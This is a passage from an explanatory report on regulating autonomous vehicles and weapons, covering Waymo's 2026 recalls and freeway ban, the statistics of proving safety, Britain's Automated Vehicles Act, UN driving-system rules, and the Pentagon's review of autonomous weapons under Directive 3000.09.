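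Waymo had similar trouble with roadworks. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the system sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The company took its cars off freeways, recalled 3,871 of them, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

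*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports, from the next recall notice, at least eight more cases between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November. Three cars also entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Route 101 incident to 5 November, while Wilkins reports that three cars entered a closure a few days after the update. The date matters because only an incident after 6 November would be evidence that the second repair failed.

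From 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that a second incident contributed to the decision, in which a Waymo car appeared to try to get round highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The ban covers both driverless testing and deployment and will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo, which operates in 15 American cities, then suspended freeway driving everywhere. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports the company's statement that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Route 101 closure.

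On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns police who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) explains that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a collision in January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

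Waymo issued another recall in May, for 3,791 vehicles. According to a letter from NHTSA, the software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. In several of these cases, the cars detected something unusual but still did the wrong thing.

Emergency scenes pose the same difficulty because police and firefighters override the normal rules with gestures, cones and parked vehicles. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation told developers to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the department calling a car that cannot deal safely with these crews "a danger to the general public". NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, pointed out that crews do not bring extra people to move a stranded car. The agency planned meetings with developers, but it had no standard on emergency scenes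 to enforce against them.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

A fleet can have specific defects and still crash less often than human drivers do. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), by a team led by Waymo researchers, is the most detailed comparison in a scientific journal. It covers driving without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025.

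The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, they used police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, leaving out freeways because Waymo's passenger service did not yet use them. They adjusted for Waymo's tendency to drive more in the busier parts of each city and for the many minor human crashes that nobody reports to the police. They counted crashes in both groups regardless of who was at fault.

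Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death. Because such crashes are rare, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 99 percent. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 92 percent, and injury crashes between vehicles at intersections by 96 percent. In later updates on its website, Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025 and about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

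A joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found a similar pattern in insurance claims. Waymo's cars had two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

Waymo employees carried out or helped with all this work, which is a reason for caution, although the crash reports are public and outsiders can repeat much of the analysis. The limits of the data are more serious. Police record injuries less consistently than a company with cameras on every car does, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so a careful, sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. The journal comparison also does not cover freeways, where Waymo's most recent trouble occurred.

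When Waymo's safety board considered the school-bus fault, it looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally. Under recall law, however, NHTSA can order a repair even if human drivers do this more often than Waymo's cars, because an avoidable fault can still create an unreasonable risk. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver may care most about average safety, but a regulator also has to consider the particular fault, since the company can fix it in every car at once.

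### Why nobody can prove safety before deployment

The figures above are for injuries. Proving that a fleet causes no more deaths than human drivers takes far longer, because deaths are so rare per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), used the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a driverless fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, with a death rate of *r* per mile. If deaths occur independently, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. For 95 percent confidence that the fleet is no worse, a run without deaths has to be long enough that such a fleet would manage it only 5 percent of the time. That requires e<sup>−*rn*</sup> to equal 0.05, so *rn* must be about 3.0. Then:

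*n* = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. They estimated that showing a fleet is 20 percent better than human drivers, rather than just no worse, would take about 11 billion miles of driving.

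The test would also often fail systems that are safer than human drivers. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would still fail about one time in four. Somebody must also decide which deaths count. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. That death is little evidence about Waymo's software, but excluding such cases would require judging who was to blame in every crash, for human drivers as well.

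A large commercial fleet covers the distance much faster than a test fleet. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drove 150 miles a day, they would reach 275 million miles in a little over 13 months. At the same daily distance, 100 test cars would need about 50 years. So the evidence on deaths becomes available only after a company has deployed the cars in large numbers, and a regulator that required it before approval would have to wait decades.

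Software updates further weaken the calculation, which assumes that the same driver covers all the miles. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared with one release in August 2025, after its cars had driven for years without it. A long safe record on older software is good evidence about a new version only if the changes are small or the company has tested them well.

Regulators can track more frequent events, such as injuries, instead of deaths. The human rate in the RAND study was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same calculation for injuries gives about 3.9 million miles. A modest pilot could cover that distance, but injury rates are a guide to deaths only if the two fall together. A system might avoid most low-speed collisions in a city and still make a rare, lethal mistake at 65 miles per hour.

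Regulators can still approve vehicles before deployment, which is the premise of type-approval systems in Britain and elsewhere, but they have to use other evidence, such as track tests, simulations and safety cases. Approval also works better in stages. A company could begin with a few cars on slow streets, and the regulator could allow higher speeds or more cars as its safety record grows. California's permits roughly follow this pattern, and the freeway ban moved Waymo back a stage without ending its service in the cities.

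### A federal driving test

NHTSA is trying to fill the gap in its standards by testing how cars drive. In July 2026, Morrison described a plan to identify "behavioral competencies", the things a driving system must be able to do, and tests to measure them. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency will first ask the public and industry for comments, and hopes to have final requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In September, the U.S. Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

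Morrison wants makers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes the tests. Makers would still certify their own cars, but for the first time they would also have to certify how the cars drive. NHTSA expects the tests to be objective, practicable and repeatable, and to account for where and how a company intends its cars to operate. It also plans to choose some measures that predict safety and others that track it once the cars are in use.

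Waymo's recalls suggest how difficult the tests will be to write. A simple school-bus test might check only whether the car stops. Many of the faulty cars did stop but then drove on too soon, so they would have passed unless the test continued until the bus retracted its stop arm. A fixed test is easy to repeat, but developers can tune their software to it. Varying the test would make that harder, but would also make the test harder to call objective. NHTSA will also have to decide whether a company must repeat the tests after every software release. If retesting isn't required, an update could introduce a fault like the school-bus one into a certified car.

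NHTSA is also removing rules that make sense only for human drivers. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that only software will ever drive. Popa (2026), in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, notes that the required stopping distances would stay the same. The proposal would therefore remove a design standard but keep the performance standard. Morrison has also said NHTSA will consider changing rules on mirrors and rules that refer to steering wheels.

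The main beneficiaries would be Zoox and Tesla, whose Cybercab is a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reported in July that Tesla had started to produce Cybercabs but had not yet deployed them widely. NHTSA has opened an investigation of the Cybercab. The agency may finish removing the old equipment rules well before it has a driving test to replace them. A car would then need less hardware to meet federal standards, but its driving would still be subject only to recalls and state permits.

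Congress could settle some of these questions by statute, but its members have struggled to agree. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate never passed its own version. Representative Robert Latta introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act in 2026. It would require developers to prepare a safety case, raise the limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year, and stop states from setting their own performance rules for driving systems. The safety case would address part of what went wrong at Uber. Depending on how courts read it, the limit on states could weaken a useful safeguard, because in both the Cruise and Waymo cases states used their permits to take the cars off the road quickly.

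Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a narrower bill in July 2026. The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would set national procedures for driverless cars that encounter emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). San Francisco officials supported it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

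## Self-driving cars in Britain and under UN rules, where approval comes first

In Britain, officials will judge how a self-driving car drives before it may carry people without a driver. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the decision to the Secretary of State for Transport. Much of the Act is not yet in force, so no car has been through the whole process. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules that also require makers to show in advance that their vehicles are safe, and Britain plans to use these rules in its own approvals.

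### As safe as a careful and competent driver

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it is designed or adapted to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road in order to step in at once. Uber's test car in Tempe would not have counted, because it had a safety driver. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Both depend on place and conditions, so a car might pass for city streets in dry weather but not for motorways in fog.

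The minister must write a statement of safety principles to settle what "acceptably" means, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it before the minister can authorise any car. The principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without the cars.

In June 2026 the government published a draft with ten principles, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). A self-driving car should, for example, obey the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, deal safely with emergency crews and stay within the limits of its design. Another principle is that anyone who compares a car with human drivers should use data from similar places, and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's American comparison would not meet this standard,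 because its human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The department cites Waymo's results as a sign that today's fleets drive better than the average driver, but they could still drive worse than a careful one.

The standard has been in dispute for years. In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England, Wales and Scotland, set out three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. The people they consulted agreed only that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general. When the last government proposed the "competent and careful" option, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it. Some critics think that standard is too low for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. The department replies that careful drivers are already better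 than average, that nobody has defined a higher standard that officials could measure, and that a British standard above the UN's would delay the cars and their benefits.

Some people wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department rejected this because British pilot schemes will be too small to give statistically reliable results, and because collision figures arrive only after the cars are in use. Kalra and Paddock's calculations showed the same problem for American fleets. Officials will therefore assess how the cars drive. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle designs, to adapt the framework that examiners use for human drivers to self-driving cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems,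 and its benchmark would be a driver good enough to train as an examiner.

The approach is practical because examiners can observe a car's behaviour before it goes into service. But it assumes that a car that drives like a careful person will also crash as rarely as that person would. Human driving tests can be short because examiners know roughly what kinds of mistakes people make. A machine may drive well for hours and then do something no person would, as Cruise's car did when it dragged a woman along the road.

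### Who answers for the car

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the company that made the car or its software. This company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and must keep the car up to the standard of the self-driving test. If the car breaks traffic law, the minister can order the company to prevent a repeat, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. In California, police could not even send a company a notice until the state changed its law.

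Some self-driving cars will still need a person who can take over, whom the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the user-in-charge. If an authorised car speeds while driving itself along the motorway, a user-in-charge who is reading a book commits no offence. The car may ask the person to take over, but must allow enough time for it. The person's immunity ends when that time runs out, but the car must still deal safely with someone who fails to respond. If it doesn't, the person keeps the immunity for what the car does as a result. The user-in-charge must still be sober and qualified to drive, pay tolls, and take responsibility for where the car is parked after they get out.

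If a car needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee each journey and respond to problems. One company may be both the operator and the authorised self-driving entity.

The Act also deals with the problem California had with Cruise, where a regulator did not get the full facts. A company commits a crime if it gives the minister false information about safety or withholds information that the law requires. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain type of dangerous incident and an incident of that type then kills or seriously injures someone. The government can require each company to name a person responsible for the information, who can be imprisoned for the offence. Senior managers who agreed to the offence are also liable. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions.

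Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find out what caused them. Like America's NTSB, they do not decide who was to blame, which may make witnesses more willing to talk. They can investigate near misses as well as crashes, demand data, search premises and take evidence away. But they are less independent than the NTSB, because they are civil servants appointed by the transport minister, who also authorises the cars.

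### What is in force, and what has run in London

The first large part of the Act to take effect covers permits for taxi and bus services that use self-driving vehicles, including trials. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for a permit that frees them from ordinary taxi, minicab and bus law in a particular area. A permit can last up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation*. Digital Policy Alert also records that the government brought this part into force except for the section on civil penalties for companies that break the permit rules.

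The system for authorising vehicles was not yet in force in June 2026, when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* was last updated on the government's legislation website. That month the roads minister told Parliament's Transport Committee to expect the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

British trials of self-driving vehicles have so far kept staff on board. From 2023 to 2025, self-driving buses carried passengers between Fife and Edinburgh with a safety driver at the wheel. London's first robotaxi service began in September 2026, when Uber started offering rides in cars that use software from the British company Wayve (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had licensed the cars as ordinary minicabs, which legally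 need a driver. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reported that the new permits remained unused. The cars still carried licensed drivers at the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). These drivers have no immunity, since nobody has authorised the cars.

Transport for London (TfL) can block driverless services in London, because the government needs its consent to issue a permit there. But the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) points out that this is TfL's only chance to have a say. The committee wants TfL to issue and withdraw the permits itself and to limit the size of fleets. American states and cities have had a similar argument, because one level of government controls the streets while another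 sets the vehicle rules.

### The UN's two sets of rules

The UN rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe but has members from all over the world. Session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, show that an expert group co-chaired by Japan drafted them. A working party of government delegates approved the drafts in January 2026, after about ten years of work, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. The forum adopted them on 24 June, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

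The UN has two sets of rules because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, such as Britain, Japan and the members of the EU. Once one country's authority has approved a driving system, other countries that apply the regulation generally accept the approval. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, and the Department for Transport expected it to take effect in early 2027. The other set, a Global Technical Regulation, contains technical requirements but no approval procedure, so self-certification countries such as the United States can use it too. It isn't binding there until NHTSA writes it into American rules.

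Both documents require a maker to show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk, but neither sets a single pass mark, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles. The maker first needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and checking software changes. Then it writes a safety case for the particular driving system and supports it with tests.

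Suppose the safety case claims that a car will stop for a child who runs out from behind a parked van. Engineers can simulate thousands of combinations of speed, distance and light. They can then repeat a few of them on a track with a dummy, both to test the car and to check whether the simulator is realistic. Drives on public roads test the car against events that nobody planned. Once the car is in service, the maker must monitor it and report incidents, and these reports may show that an assumption in the safety case was wrong.

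The authority checks the company's procedures as well as the car because the software will keep changing. Waymo's school-bus fault was introduced by an update, long after a first approval would have been complete. If an authority has checked how a company tests its updates, it has at least some influence over versions it has never seen.

Safety cases fit type approval better than self-certification. American vehicle standards have to be objective, so that a maker can test its own car and know whether it passes. NHTSA could easily require every maker to have a safety case, but whether the case is convincing is a matter of judgement. Under self-certification the maker would judge its own case, and NHTSA might not disagree until after a crash.

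### The engineering standards behind an approval

Officials and manufacturers need common methods for finding hazards and presenting evidence. Engineers had published the three main standards for this before Parliament passed the Act and the UN adopted its rules.

ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2011, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list what could go wrong and rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control. The worse the ratings, the stricter the requirements for design and testing. If the power steering fails, a driver can often still steer to the side of the road, but a driverless taxi has nobody to do so and may need a second steering system.

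A car can also be dangerous when nothing in it has broken. Low sun may dazzle a camera, or the software may not recognise a lorry lying on its side. ISO 21448, published in preliminary form in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards like these. Under it, engineers look for conditions that could cause dangerous behaviour, then test for ones they have not thought of. Uber's crash in Tempe was largely a failure of this kind, and only ISO 26262 of the three standards existed at the time.

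UL 4600, published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, lists many topics that a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover, including maintenance, software updates and the behaviour of other road users. This helps reviewers notice what a company has left out. The standard also calls for an independent assessment.

None of the standards specifies how much risk the public should accept, so Parliament had to set its own measure, and it chose the careful and competent driver. The Act does not make the standards compulsory, but a maker that ignored them would need another way to persuade officials that it had looked for the same hazards.

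### One robotaxi, from application to crash investigation

Suppose a company wants to run 20 driverless taxis in Bristol in 2028, after the full framework is due to be in force. It first tests them with safety drivers at the wheel. These trials should reveal common problems, such as hesitation at mini-roundabouts, but probably not a fault that appears once in a million miles.

The company then applies for type approval. The Vehicle Certification Agency examines the company's safety case, procedures and test methods. The agency might find that a backup brake responds too slowly, or that the simulator makes wet roads look safer than they are. It is less likely to think of a dangerous situation that the company's engineers missed.

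Next, the minister decides whether to authorise the cars. The Department for Transport has not yet consulted on the details, but officials will be able to use simulations, track tests and drives on real roads. If the cars brake too late in heavy rain, the minister can authorise them only for dry or lightly wet roads. Officials can also catch software that learned to drive in Arizona and handles narrow British streets badly.

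For its operator licence, the company must show it can detect and deal with problems during journeys, such as a car stopping across a bus lane. The passenger permit brings in local concerns, including faults that a car could have even if it passed every driving test. The London Assembly's committee heard no convincing plan for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency, and it learned that the cars on trial could not take wheelchairs.

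After the taxis go into service, one of them turns left across a cyclist and seriously injures her. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates her without her having to prove that the software was defective, and can then try to recover the money from the company. The minister can suspend the authorisation immediately on suspicion that the cars no longer meet the standard, a power that NHTSA does not have.

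An inspector obtains the car's data and finds that an update six weeks earlier made the software treat cyclists who stopped beside the car as parked objects. The finding applies to every car with the same software. In a separate enquiry, the minister's officials discover that the company hid two earlier near misses. The company and its managers may face prosecution. If the company had reported the near misses, officials might have stopped the taxis before the woman was injured.

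The Act also lets the government require police forces and local councils to report incidents, such as a driverless car running a red light, in case the company does not. Police may signal a driverless car to stop, and the car breaks traffic law if it fails to obey a signal that it could reasonably be expected to recognise.

### Delay, and evidence from the maker

When the Act became law in May 2024, the Department for Transport said self-driving vehicles could be on British roads by 2026. The full framework is now due in late 2027, while driverless taxis already carry passengers in American cities. If self-driving cars are as safe as Waymo's figures suggest, then during the wait people will be hurt in crashes that the cars would have avoided.

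Much of this delay comes from writing regulations and consulting on them, which Britain has to do only once, so it is a poor guide to how long officials will take to approve each car. American companies have sometimes waited too, as Zoox did for its exemption. The first British fleets would be small and prevent few injuries, though each year's delay postpones the time when fleets are large enough to prevent many.

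The London Assembly's committee doubts that American safety results will apply to London's complex streets. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, also questioned the companies' safety claims when he spoke to the committee. The permits partly answer both sides, because they let companies run small driverless pilots and collect British evidence before the rest of the Act is in force. But a company in London needs TfL's consent, and by October TfL had neither published guidance on how it would decide nor said when it would.

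A second objection is that approval relies heavily on the company's own evidence. The company writes the safety case, builds the simulator, runs most of the tests and knows its software far better than any official, so approval might give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating the UN rules as "the definitive validation of this technology".

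The threat of prison discourages lying to the minister, and reports from police and councils give officials facts that the company does not control. Neither helps much when a company is honestly overconfident. Uber could have truthfully described its reliance on safety drivers in a safety case. To catch an error like that, officials have to question the company's assumptions and run tests that its engineers did not choose. Britain's driving examiners already do something similar with human learners, who do not choose their own tests. To test self-driving cars, officials will need people who understand the software, and access to the company's simulator or one of their own.

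## The Pentagon's review board for autonomous weapons

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior US defense officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before the military develops them, and again before it puts them into service. The Department of Defense first issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Britain also requires approval before self-driving cars can be used, but the Pentagon is judging weapons that it wants to buy, and the public sees little of the process.

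The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive does not ban any kind of weapon, contrary to some news reports. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive sets out what a weapon must be able to do and who must approve it. Because it is department policy, not a statute, officials can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

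The directive applies to weapons according to what they do, whether or not they contain AI. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quotes an official who expected some autonomous weapons to have no AI. The directive excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Horowitz explained that other policies already govern cyber systems (DefenseScoop, 2023). Software that only recommends targets to an officer is probably excluded too, since the directive does not cover systems that are not weapons.

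### Who selects the target

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group to attack. The definition therefore depends on whether a person or the software chooses the target, not on how sophisticated the software is. The 2012 version referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time. The revision dropped the word "human", but its glossary still defines an operator as a person.

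Operator-supervised weapons, which have a human on the loop, also count as autonomous, because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target. Many guided missiles belong in this category, including "fire and forget" missiles that need no operator guidance after launch.

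A specific target group must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model. Without this limit, an operator could "select" all the enemy's tanks at once, and a weapon that found and attacked them by itself would count as semi-autonomous.

### One drone, two categories

Suppose an operator watching a small attack drone's video feed sees an enemy supply lorry and marks it on the screen. The drone follows the lorry and dives into it, even if the enemy jams the radio link. Software does all the tracking and steering, but a person chose the lorry, so the drone is semi-autonomous. If it can attack only in this way, it does not need the senior review.

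Now suppose the operator draws a box on a map and sends the same drone to attack any supply lorry of that model inside it. The drone searches the area, finds three lorries and picks one. The operator chose only a type of target, so the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon, and senior officials must approve it before development and before use. They would have to approve it even if a supervisor could stop the drone. If the drone had to wait for the operator to choose one of the three lorries, it would be semi-autonomous again.

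The two drones could differ only in their software, so an update could move a drone from one category to the other. Under the directive, a weapon with both modes needs the review, as does an ordinary weapon that engineers later make autonomous, unless another exemption applies.

Some cases are harder to classify. If the operator marks a convoy and the drone decides which lorry to hit, a person has still selected a specific group. But if the convoy scatters into civilian traffic, the drone may lock on to the wrong lorry. Some homing missiles switch on their seekers only after launch. The directive classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets will be in view. So the weapon's category depends partly on how well people use it, which an examiner cannot check from the software.

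### Human judgment and testing

Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. In the lorry example, a commander might exercise judgment by checking that the area has no civilian traffic and limiting the search to 20 minutes, without anyone having to see the lorry before the drone hits it.

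Operators need to understand the weapon well enough to make such decisions. The controls must therefore show clearly what the operator must do and what the weapon will do by itself, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military must also train operators in the weapon's limits.

Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. For the drone, that could mean decoy lorries, smoke or false navigation signals. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, it must break off or ask for further instructions. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour. If the weapon contains AI, they have to confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly.

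The directive sets no benchmark comparable to Britain's "careful and competent" driver. Developers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the glossary adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The Pentagon's research chief is supposed to oversee work on minimum reliability thresholds, but the directive contains no figures. A numerical limit would be difficult to set because an error rate that is tolerable against warships far out at sea might be unacceptable in a town.

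The directive also addresses updates that make a tested system unsafe, the problem that Waymo's school-bus fault exposed. After a weapon's first operational test, engineers must check that later changes have not weakened its critical safety features. Testers treat the weapon as moving between operating states, which for a drone might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning. A change that adds a new state requires further tests. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, for instance by letting it go from searching to attacking without a pause, the whole system may need testing again.

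The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, largely decides how much retesting happens. The Congressional Research Service says a system must be retested after any change to its operating state, including one caused by machine learning. But the directive itself calls for "appropriate and tailored" tests at the director's instruction, so a light check could be enough.

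### How the senior review works

Before a weapon enters formal development, three officials must all approve it: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before the weapon goes into service, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees purchasing, must approve it in place of the research under secretary.

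Before a weapon is developed, the officials check that its design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps attacks within the intended time and area. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. They review the weapon again before it enters service. By then, tests must have shown that trained people can use it lawfully and that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour fast enough. Lawyers must have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

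"Formal development" begins only after engineers have reviewed a preliminary design, so laboratories can build and test early versions without the three officials' approval. A weapon that a company develops at its own expense and sells to the Pentagon ready-made would apparently need approval only before it enters service. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version.

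The 2023 revision created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which advises the three reviewing officials but has no vote. Its members represent the policy, research and purchasing chiefs, the department's top lawyer, its chief AI officer, the test office and the Joint Staff. All must be government employees or serving members of the military. A service such as the Army can ask the group whether a drone needs the review. The group can also point out likely problems before the service submits the drone.

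Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel, meaning military equipment, as targets. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is a typical example.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again by attacking only materiel.
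- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by jamming a drone's electronics.

All of these still go through testing and legal review. A commander may not use an exempt defensive weapon in another way without specific approval. For instance, a commander could not set an automatic gun that protects a base from rockets to select and attack vehicles outside the fence without that approval.

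The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any one of the reviewing officials may request a waiver, so an official could seek one after colleagues had refused to approve a weapon. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit on waivers. The waiver power does not cover testing and legal review, which are in separate sections of the directive, so a weapon with a waiver should still go through both.

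### Reports to Congress

Since 2023, Congress has passed three laws that require the Pentagon to report on the review, which Congress did not create. The Congressional Research Service lists the laws in its primer. The defence act for 2024 gives the Secretary of Defense 30 days to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive and explain why. The act for 2025 requires a full report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

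Members of Congress can therefore learn whether the Pentagon is using waivers to avoid the review, and can question officials or withhold money if they object. These reporting duties do not give Congress a veto over any particular weapon. The reports go to committees, so the public may never see them.

### Objections to the review

Critics have long complained that "appropriate" can mean almost anything. A commander who approves each strike exercises human judgment, but so might one who releases 100 drones over a region for a day. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government defended "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible term, because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons and situations. This is a good reason not to require the same form of approval for every weapon, since a crew defending a ship against a dozen missiles may have no time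 to approve each shot. But the department could still explain what it considers appropriate for each type of weapon, as Britain is trying to do for driving with its safety principles.

Critics also object to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, because a person's choice of target may be a formality. If software finds the lorry, labels it hostile and puts it at the top of a list, a tired operator may accept it within seconds. The weapon would still count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from the senior review. But if three senior Pentagon officials had to review every guided missile, they would have less time for weapons that raise new questions. The exemption is reasonable where operators examine each target. Testers could measure this by, for example, counting how often operators reject a wrong suggestion.

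The military branch that wants a weapon is also the first to judge whether it is exempt from review. The directive calls for a written record of that decision before development and again before the weapon enters service, but doesn't require the branch to consult the working group. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for clarity about who decides when a weapon needs the review. A mistaken exemption could matter more than a weak review, because the three officials might never hear of the weapon.

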